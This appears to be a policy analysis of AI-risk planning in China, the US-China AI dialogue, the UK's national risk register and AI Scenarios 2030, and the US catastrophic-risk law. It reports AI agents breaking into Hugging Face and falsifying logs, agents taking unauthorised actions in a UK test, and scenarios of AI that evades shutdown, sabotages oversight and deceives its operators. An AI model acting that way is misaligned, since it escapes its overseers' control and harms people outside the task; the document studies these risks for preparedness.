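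Few of these texts bind anyone outside the government. The 2017 plan and the Five-Year Plan direct ministries and local officials and shape their budgets. They affect companies mainly through subsidies, contracts and later regulation. The framework is guidance and does not require developers to install circuit breakers. China does have binding rules on AI, but Sheehan and Singer say their main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content. Legislators added AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and as of March 2026 a comprehensive AI law did not look imminent.

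### The dialogue with the United States

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a day later the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had also said that the two leaders agreed to use the new American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

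The talks therefore cover AI in general, and reports that they concern superintelligence are easy to misunderstand. For example, Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) describes a channel for systems that both governments define as superintelligence. The Bulgarian report correctly notes that the announcement did not specify the channel's format, the institutions that would run it or the procedures they would follow.

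In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would first require each government to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country.

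VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. If agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick and credible warning could prevent that mistake, but giving one would mean admitting a failure to a rival and perhaps revealing what an unreleased model can do. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

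US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up the direct channel, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Bessent also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sharing this might be more useful than the channel, because tests can find a problem before there is an incident to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Relying on the military commitment would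 be unwise until China confirms it in similar words.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a Chinese pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington moved to tighten its restrictions on advanced chips. Under the September announcements, another round of the dialogue was due by November. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate round or said that the incident channel was working.

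### Is China planning for AGI?

On one reading, China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, and AGI is secondary. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* takes this view of the Five-Year Plan. The plan has a chapter on using AI in factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices, and its planners want industry-specific models as well as general ones. The newsletter on the plan reaches a similar conclusion, noting that many passages repeat an earlier policy on adopting AI almost word for word.

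Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining the two aims in a single state-directed project, and that AGI has been part of the strategy since 2017. As evidence from that year, it cites a phrase in the development plan that it translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence". DigiChina appears to translate the same item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", one entry in a long list of research topics. The argument from 2017 is weak if it depends on Jamestown's translation.

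More recent evidence makes a stronger case for the second reading. The Five-Year Plan includes feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, but these clusters would help a company that only wanted to serve more customers as well as one trying to build AGI, so their inclusion does not settle the matter. The plan's brief treatment of general AI does not settle it either, since a government can spend heavily on something it describes briefly, and private companies can pursue AGI without being told to by the state.

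The first reading describes China's priorities better, judging by the published texts. Sheehan and Singer also judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and practice. This matters for American arguments about a race with China, because a country mainly trying to automate its factories may not be racing to build AGI.

There is firmer evidence that China has begun to plan for the dangers, and it doesn't depend on the translation of "general AI". The 2025 framework includes loss of control, and the Five-Year Plan includes emergency response. A binding requirement for developers to report serious incidents would be a good sign that the planning had gone further. Triolo's account suggests that the channel with Washington cannot work properly without such a requirement.

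## The UK's national risk assessments

The UK government scores possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, and uses the scores to plan for floods, pandemics and attacks. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and lasting pressure, and assess it in a separate document instead of scoring it this way. The science department has also kept an AI risk register that includes loss of control, but emergency planners work mainly from a different list.

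### How a risk gets onto the register

The UK government assesses national risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 risks, up from 89 in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that a lead department owns each risk and uses a common method to estimate its likelihood and impact. Panels of experts then challenge the estimates.

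The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older Cabinet Office paper, apparently from about 2019, that describes how a risk was added to the national risk assessment. The department proposing it had to give a steering group its reasons and sources. The group asked whether the event would have consequences that no existing entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would fall on the matrix of likelihood and impact. Officials set some proposals aside for later review because the impact was too small, the event too unlikely or the description too specific. They could also set a risk aside because there was too little evidence to assess it, an objection that would be hard to overcome for AGI or superintelligence.

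Once a risk is included in the assessment, the department responsible for it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

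Deciding which scenarios are plausible takes judgement, and for AI this could be the main dispute. One official might imagine a model that copies itself onto a few rented computers, while another might imagine one that disables payment systems across Europe. They would give very different impact scores before either had estimated a probability.

The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 on two scales. The likelihood bands below come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the deaths and costs are examples from its *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

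| Score | Likelihood of happening at least once in the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials look at seven kinds of impact, including damage to essential services, security and the environment. Each step up the table is roughly a fivefold or tenfold increase, so one matrix can include both a rail accident and a pandemic. The top score still covers very different disasters. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill is in the same cell as a failure of the drinking water supply.

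Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would not fit neatly into either group. It could cause harm that no person intended, as in an accident, but it might also look for weak targets and adapt to defences, as an attacker would. Its classification matters because the government looks further ahead for accidents than for attacks.

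### The time horizon and the likelihood floor

The 2026 guide gives a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks and a two-year horizon for malicious ones, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticise the assessment for excluding emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. Mengesha and colleagues cite two works for it, from 2018 and 2021, but Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* noted in 2023 that the government had extended the horizon to five years for other risks. An early version of the assessment covered 20 years, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, so a longer horizon would not be new.

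Under the older Cabinet Office paper, departments generally needed evidence that an event had at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. (The paper also gives this floor as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million and presumably a slip for 0.001%.) The 2026 guide does not mention a floor, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies. The floor was very low, equivalent to about 0.005% over five years, which is a fortieth of the upper limit of the lowest likelihood band.

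The horizon can exclude events that are much more likely. Suppose a type of AI accident is impossible for the next five years and then has a 1% chance of happening each year. Its likelihood within five years is zero, so it gets no entry. Its likelihood within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the same 1% annual chance began today, the accident would have a 4.9% likelihood within five years and would score 3.

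The government updates the assessment on a rolling basis, so this accident would join the list in a year's time, when the five-year period would include the first dangerous year. Officials would then have four years to prepare, whereas they would have only one if they classed the event as malicious. Four years might be enough to pass a law and train a team, but one year probably would not be.

The example also depends on officials knowing when the danger will begin, which they do not for AI. If they thought there was a 10% chance that it had already begun, the likelihood within five years would be at least 10% of 4.9%, or about 0.5%, and the accident would score 2. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that it had begun would make the likelihood for the next year 1 in 100,000, exactly the old floor. So the horizon justifies leaving out loss of control only if officials are almost certain that it is more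 than five years away.

The prime minister does not seem that certain. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee at the end of November 2026 that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He relied on research by the government's AI Security Institute, which found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling every five months or less. At one doubling every five months, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years, so even the shorter horizon covers a great deal of change in AI.

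### Where AI appears

AI is missing from the matrix mainly because the government classes it as a chronic risk. Departments used to score chronic risks by describing an increase in the problem over a set period, but the government dropped these risks from the register after the 2020 edition. The 2025 edition merely lists 26 of them, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". A short passage gives examples of what AI could do, which include increasing harmful misinformation and, if handled badly, making the economy less competitive, but not loss of control.

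In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a fuller account of the 26 risks with a four-page chapter on AI. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains that scoring by probability works less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. Officials gathered evidence on the current state of each risk, used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks would affect one another.

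They also suggested an exercise for businesses and other organisations. Participants pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios that combine them, and follow the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In one sample scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe while a shortage of skilled staff leaves many firms undefended.

This approach needs neither a time horizon nor a probability, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. The measures in the analysis are examples and may not be current policy. The government plans to publish a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. By then, the 2025 chapter on AI will probably be badly out of date. In April 2026, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to share with Parliament and the public the analysis made for managing chronic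 technology risks, including AI.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios involving loss of control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say yes or no in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer. Jarvis pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and added that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios". The answer confirms that part of the government has considered the danger, but it gives no likelihood or impact scores. A list of papers from UK Parliament (2026) shows that a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade existed by November, so the AI register may have moved to another department.

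The July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register gives more attention to what people might do with AI. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* cited the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI and announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that these three each have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. None of the new risks the government described involves an AI system acting outside human control.

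Another new entry, digital resilience failure, covers accidents like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts its likelihood at 1% to more than 25% and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five bands. Officials included a risk this uncertain, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave out loss of control over AI.

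AI can reasonably be called a chronic risk, because job losses and deepfakes can do damage over many years and an emergency response would not help much with either. At every update, departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen acute ones. For example, the department responsible for a cyber risk has to consider attackers who use AI. This requirement works less well for a new kind of emergency that is not yet listed in the assessment and that no department is responsible for.

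The government could treat AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. It already lists antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and outbreaks of infectious disease as acute ones. It could likewise keep its chapter on the gradual effects of AI and add loss of control as an acute risk.

### The influenza plan and COVID-19

Listing a risk as acute does not guarantee good preparation for it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government planned for influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

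Officials concentrated on influenza because they assumed that any new disease spread through the air would have a lot in common with it, so a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases. This was partly sensible, but a plan that relies on sick people staying at home fails when many of those spreading the disease do not know they have it.

A government could make the same mistake with AI if its only loss-of-control scenario involved a model in one British data centre with a cooperative owner. A plan to telephone the owner would be useless against a model running in several countries, even if officials had accurately estimated the probability of an escape.

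The government has changed its pandemic planning since COVID-19. In 2023 it stopped basing the worst case on influenza, and the 2026 edition instead uses "disease X", an unknown pathogen. The Cabinet Office reports that its approach now includes all five routes of transmission. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the method of the National Security Risk Assessment, partly so that departments consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method, had recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. These changes answer the criticism about influenza well, but using several scenarios per risk will help with loss of control over AI only if officials include that risk in the assessment.

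### Testing what the government can do

After the 2023 register came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that officials should assess how vulnerable the UK is to acute risks as well as how likely those risks are. It wanted them to consider whether existing safeguards worked, what the government could do in a crisis and how fast the danger would develop.

In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials reviewed 23 response capabilities to check whether the government was prepared for the consequences of its reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team, with support from the Government Office for Science, challenged their conclusions. Many emergencies have similar consequences, so the government keeps stockpiles and expert teams that it can use whatever the cause. These are also useful in emergencies caused by AI, because a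 hospital whose computers have failed needs much the same help whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent.

Mengesha and colleagues, who have piloted a way of planning for AI crises without a forecast, say the assessment is the only current UK route to preparing for acute AI emergencies. They think it lacks a suitable set of AI scenarios. Without one, officials could establish that hospitals would keep running but not know whether anyone could locate and stop the AI system. That would be a serious gap, because an AI system might keep attacking, unlike a flood, which eventually recedes.

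Simultaneous emergencies are also difficult to assess. Under the older method, officials scored each event separately and only noted which others might accompany it. In another written answer, *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) said that policymakers are still encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. An AI system that attacked power, water and payments together could overwhelm a government that was prepared for each attack separately.

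The government keeps the results of the National Capabilities Assessment internal. The Cabinet Office has said the government is addressing "systemic findings" from the 2026 round, without explaining what they were, so outsiders cannot judge how well the UK would cope with an AI emergency.

It is also unclear which department would take charge in an emergency. In March 2026, an MP asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. The technology minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the AI Security Institute's research and a project that distributes up to £27 million for work on making AI follow people's goals. This research could help prevent an emergency, but the reply named no coordinating body. In October, the government promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater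 safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, which would cost little.

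## The UK's AI Scenarios 2030

The UK government also plans for AI with scenarios, which, unlike its risk register, do not rely on likelihood scores. The Government Office for Science, led by the chief scientific adviser, has published two sets of five possible scenarios for 2030. In the most dangerous scenario, an AI system that outperforms experts at almost every mental task controls critical systems and hides its goals from the people running it. The office leaves each department to decide how to respond to these scenarios.

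### How the office built the scenarios

The Government Office for Science published the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in April 2025, but officials wrote it quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 important and unpredictable factors and grouped them into five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

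They gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes in pairs and eliminated combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2³ ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help pick the five that were most diverse and interesting, rather than the most likely.

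The Government Office for Science wrote the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and published it on 15 June 2026. It keeps the first set's general approach but separates AI's effect on jobs from the use of AI, since a firm can use a lot of AI without dismissing anyone. This gives six uncertainties, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each. The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of June 2026.

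### Three trajectories and five futures

If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. It writes nearly all software, but it struggles with open-ended work and sometimes needs a person to step in. Two scenarios assume this level of capability. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliability limit what people let AI do, and a market correction in 2028 briefly slows growth. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. AI becomes cheap and countries like the UK depend less on the United States, but criminals and hostile states get the same tools. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

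If progress continues at its recent pace, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks and can do most of a remote worker's job. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still supervise most of the work, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is just as capable, but firms hand it whole projects. Only half of the people it replaces find new work, and most of the profit goes abroad.

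If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. Take-Off is the only scenario on this trajectory.

The three trajectories roughly match augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. The office defines AGI by performance on most mental tasks, so AI on the middle trajectory qualifies. Augmented intelligence fits least well because it describes who makes the decisions, while the trajectories describe what AI can do. For example, people keep more control in Augmented Growth, where AI is at human level, than in Open Frontier, where weaker systems often have a lot of autonomy. The office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, partly because AI could transform society before reaching it.

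Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart on capability and jobs:

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI | Many compete, and anyone can afford the best models | 3 | 2 |
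| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | Regular use, with tight limits on autonomy | Use throughout the economy, with wide autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 1 |

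(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the main text has 3.)

Take-Off depends on two assumptions. The first is that the leading AI system is misaligned. During training, it develops an unnoticed tendency to resist human control. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and it deceives people so well that each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. The second assumption is that the US and China are in a race. An American public-private partnership controls the best systems, China has nationalised its AI companies and is close behind, and each side fears that falling even slightly behind could leave it defenceless. Officials therefore dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

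Each assumption makes the other more dangerous. But a department can't use Take-Off to judge whether ending the race would be enough, because no scenario combines AI this capable with good international relations.

### Testing a policy

The office suggests that departments testing a plan against the five futures look for changes that help in several of them. Suppose ministers want to give office workers who lose their jobs to AI a grant to retrain for another office job.

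| Scenario | Who would need the grant | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mainly junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy | Partly, since other office jobs survive but many people take a large pay cut |
| Open Frontier | Junior staff and some managers in technology, finance and professional services | Partly, since most find work but few of the new jobs pay well |
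| Augmented Growth | People in repetitive roles | Yes, since firms create many jobs building and overseeing AI |
| Transformation Economy | A large share of office workers, from 2029 | Mostly not, since the new jobs are largely physical or face-to-face |
| Take-Off | A large share of office workers, from 2029 | No, since most people can no longer contribute much through mental work |

The grant fails in the last two scenarios because it pays people to move from one job that AI can do to another. Ministers could fix much of this problem by letting people use the grant to train for care work or construction. That change helps a great deal if AI progress doesn't slow, and has little downside if it does.

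The office also asks departments how they would tell which future was arriving. Entry-level recruitment is a good indicator. If it fell only in software and accountancy, that would fit Slow Burn, while a collapse across many sectors would point to Transformation Economy or Take-Off. Officials should consider, too, whether the policy makes any of the futures more likely. For example, a generous grant might make firms more willing to lay people off.

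The test does not show how much money to set aside. The office describes unemployment only in broad terms, such as "recession-era levels", so the department would need its own estimates. A £5,000 grant would cost £500 million for 100,000 people and £10 billion for two million. Without likelihoods, the Treasury cannot calculate an expected cost.

### What changed between the editions

Augmented Growth is the only one of the five scenarios without a predecessor in the 2023 set. The office deliberately left out any largely favourable future that year because most of the experts thought reaching one would take government action. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance the risks with opportunities. Slow Burn was previously "AI Disappoints", a name the office dropped because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint.

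Take-Off has changed the most. It scores 1 for safety, down from 4 for its predecessor, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", partly because the office merged in another scenario about unpredictable AI. The bottom of the capability scale has also moved. In 2023 the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 was a system that only answered requests under human supervision. That limit was out of date in less than three years, because by 2026 companies were selling agents that carried out long tasks by themselves.

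The office now gives more prominence to existential harm, meaning harm that threatens humanity's survival. The first edition, from 2023, described a heated debate and reported that many experts thought such risks very unlikely, with few plausible ways for them to happen. It left them out of its key findings. The second edition includes a key finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The finding doesn't estimate a probability, so it is compatible with the view that the chance is tiny.

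The existential threat appears only in Take-Off's outlook to 2040, where the AI might use cyber attacks or dangerous science to keep or gain power. In 2030, officials in that scenario would see high growth, mass unemployment and a few odd incidents. A department testing a plan against Take-Off should therefore check that the plan works even if nobody knows the system is misaligned.

### The gaps in the method

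The office leaves out likelihoods because it thinks more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Departments may then weight the scenarios implicitly. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated advanced AI as a given. In practice this gives the two slow scenarios no weight, though it may well be the right choice for health policy.

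The scenarios also leave out any response from the UK government. If the office had included a new law, a department could not use the scenarios to find out whether that law was needed. The omission makes the scenarios less realistic, and the office conceded in the first edition that it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Foreign governments do act in the scenarios, so the UK can look more helpless than it is.

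The office also does not name anyone who must act, whereas a risk on the national register at least has a lead department. The office's reasons are that the document is not a statement of policy, and that it kept the scenarios broad so that every department could adapt them. Its foresight team offers to help. This approach is reasonable for schools or transport, where an existing department is clearly responsible, but it works badly for a runaway AI system, which every department could reasonably regard as another department's responsibility.

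A more serious gap is that departments cannot use the scenarios to test a plan against human-level AI that often escapes control, although this seems at least as plausible as the situations the scenarios cover. Both scenarios with human-level AI are fairly safe, scoring 5 and 4 for security. The unsafe scenarios have either weaker AI (Open Frontier) or far stronger AI (Take-Off).

The middle trajectory may also be too slow. The office cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Even at the doubling time of about seven months that the office uses elsewhere, AI would manage a 160-hour task, about a month's work, by around April 2028. The office describes AI as able to do month-long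 tasks by 2030 if progress merely continues. It warns that the METR figures cover only software and do not show that AI can work as independently on other tasks, so the middle trajectory could still be about right for most office work.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a similar exercise in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts, reviewed research and extrapolated trends, and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. Like the British office, they assign no probabilities.

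Their paper covers only what AI can do, with no scores for jobs, security or cooperation. It divides capability into nine parts, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, so AI can advance further in some than in others. In one variant, AI performs well but learns poorly from experience, and in another it is confined to digital work.

The OECD set includes a scenario in which AI plateaus at roughly its level of October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends. The British set has no equivalent, which looks right, since AI has already passed that level. The OECD paper treats AGI and superintelligence as variants of accelerating progress, while the British office's definition of AGI already fits AI on its middle trajectory. In both documents, AI on the "continues" path can do month-long digital tasks with high-level direction from people, so they disagree more about what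 to call AGI than about what AI will be able to do.

The similarity between the two sets is weak evidence that either is right, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, is also listed among the outside experts who helped with the British scenarios. Some descriptions of AI-guided robots are almost identical in both sets.

### Events since June 2026

Developments since publication fit a mixture of the scenarios. Advances in capability make the slow trajectory, in which AI still has trouble producing new insights, look less likely. The recent discoveries about encryption came from tests of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* from ČT24.

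AI is also doing more of the work of building AI, which sets off Take-Off. Inc. Russia reported figures from a letter that the AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister in November. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day. Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop new models fully autonomously. So far, the figures are consistent with both Take-Off and the middle trajectory, in which AI also automates a large part of this research but shortages of computing power and data slow the research down.

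Recent security incidents most closely match the Open Frontier scenario. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security test in July in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In November a cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These incidents involved agents exceeding their instructions and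 people misusing AI, neither of which requires the hidden, long-term goals that the system has in Take-Off.

Access to the best AI systems is becoming more like the Take-Off scenario, in which they reach allies and the public months late. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The institute's letter also described companies using their strongest models internally for months before release.

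The evidence on racing is mixed. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, which the companies in Take-Off would not do. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Together, these events look like AI on at least the middle trajectory with the security problems of Open Frontier, which is close to the combination missing from the set of scenarios.

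### Use in policy and the "Manchester Compact"

Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the 2026 scenarios. The office says departments across government used the first set, and it gives one detailed example. The health department interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to adapt the scenarios to health and care. The account of that exercise does not mention any policy that changed as a result.

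The government's biggest recent decisions on AI followed the institute's letter. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also wrote that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

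Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's 2027 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

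The announcement does not mention the scenarios, so it is at best indirect evidence that they influenced policy. The institute helped write both the scenarios and the warning, and the compact resembles what the office calls backcasting, in which planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Here, that future would be close to Augmented Growth, where countries share safety standards. Even in that scenario, governments struggle to confirm that others are complying, which makes independent checks the most important of the four guardrails.

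Burnham also assigned specific tasks, which the scenarios do not. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The standards will be voluntary, at least at first. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that the UK should instead consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. According to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026), MI6 head Blaise Metreweli argued in December that independent evaluators should see new AI releases before the public does, and that the UK has to work with China on AI even though Beijing is a security threat.

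American support is doubtful. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Timing is also a problem, because the leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 and the institute thinks AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably during that year. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the summit to act.

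## The US law on global catastrophic risk

A US law of December 2022 requires the federal government to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. A 2024 RAND study written for this purpose covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, but found too little evidence to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe was. The law also requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it. Neither appears to be public.

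### What the law requires

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* had supported a version from Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, as a first step towards a national preparedness plan.

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the research on the subject, uses a wider definition of existential risk that includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a superintelligence took control of the world but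 kept people alive, that could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but would be only a global catastrophe under U.S. law. The difference has little practical effect, because officials must assess both kinds of risk.

The law gives six examples of threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. It doesn't name AI, but the last example covers both a terrorist who uses AI and a system that escapes its developer's control, whether or not the system counts as AGI.

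The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment with officials from across the government, including the national security adviser and the head of NASA. The Secretary's first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each report must estimate the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also give these figures for the most worrying individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years.

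The department must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's emergency plans. Its planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military is fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions make the strategy relevant to AI because, like the UK's stockpiles and expert teams, it would be useful whatever the cause of the disaster.

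### How RAND assessed the hazards

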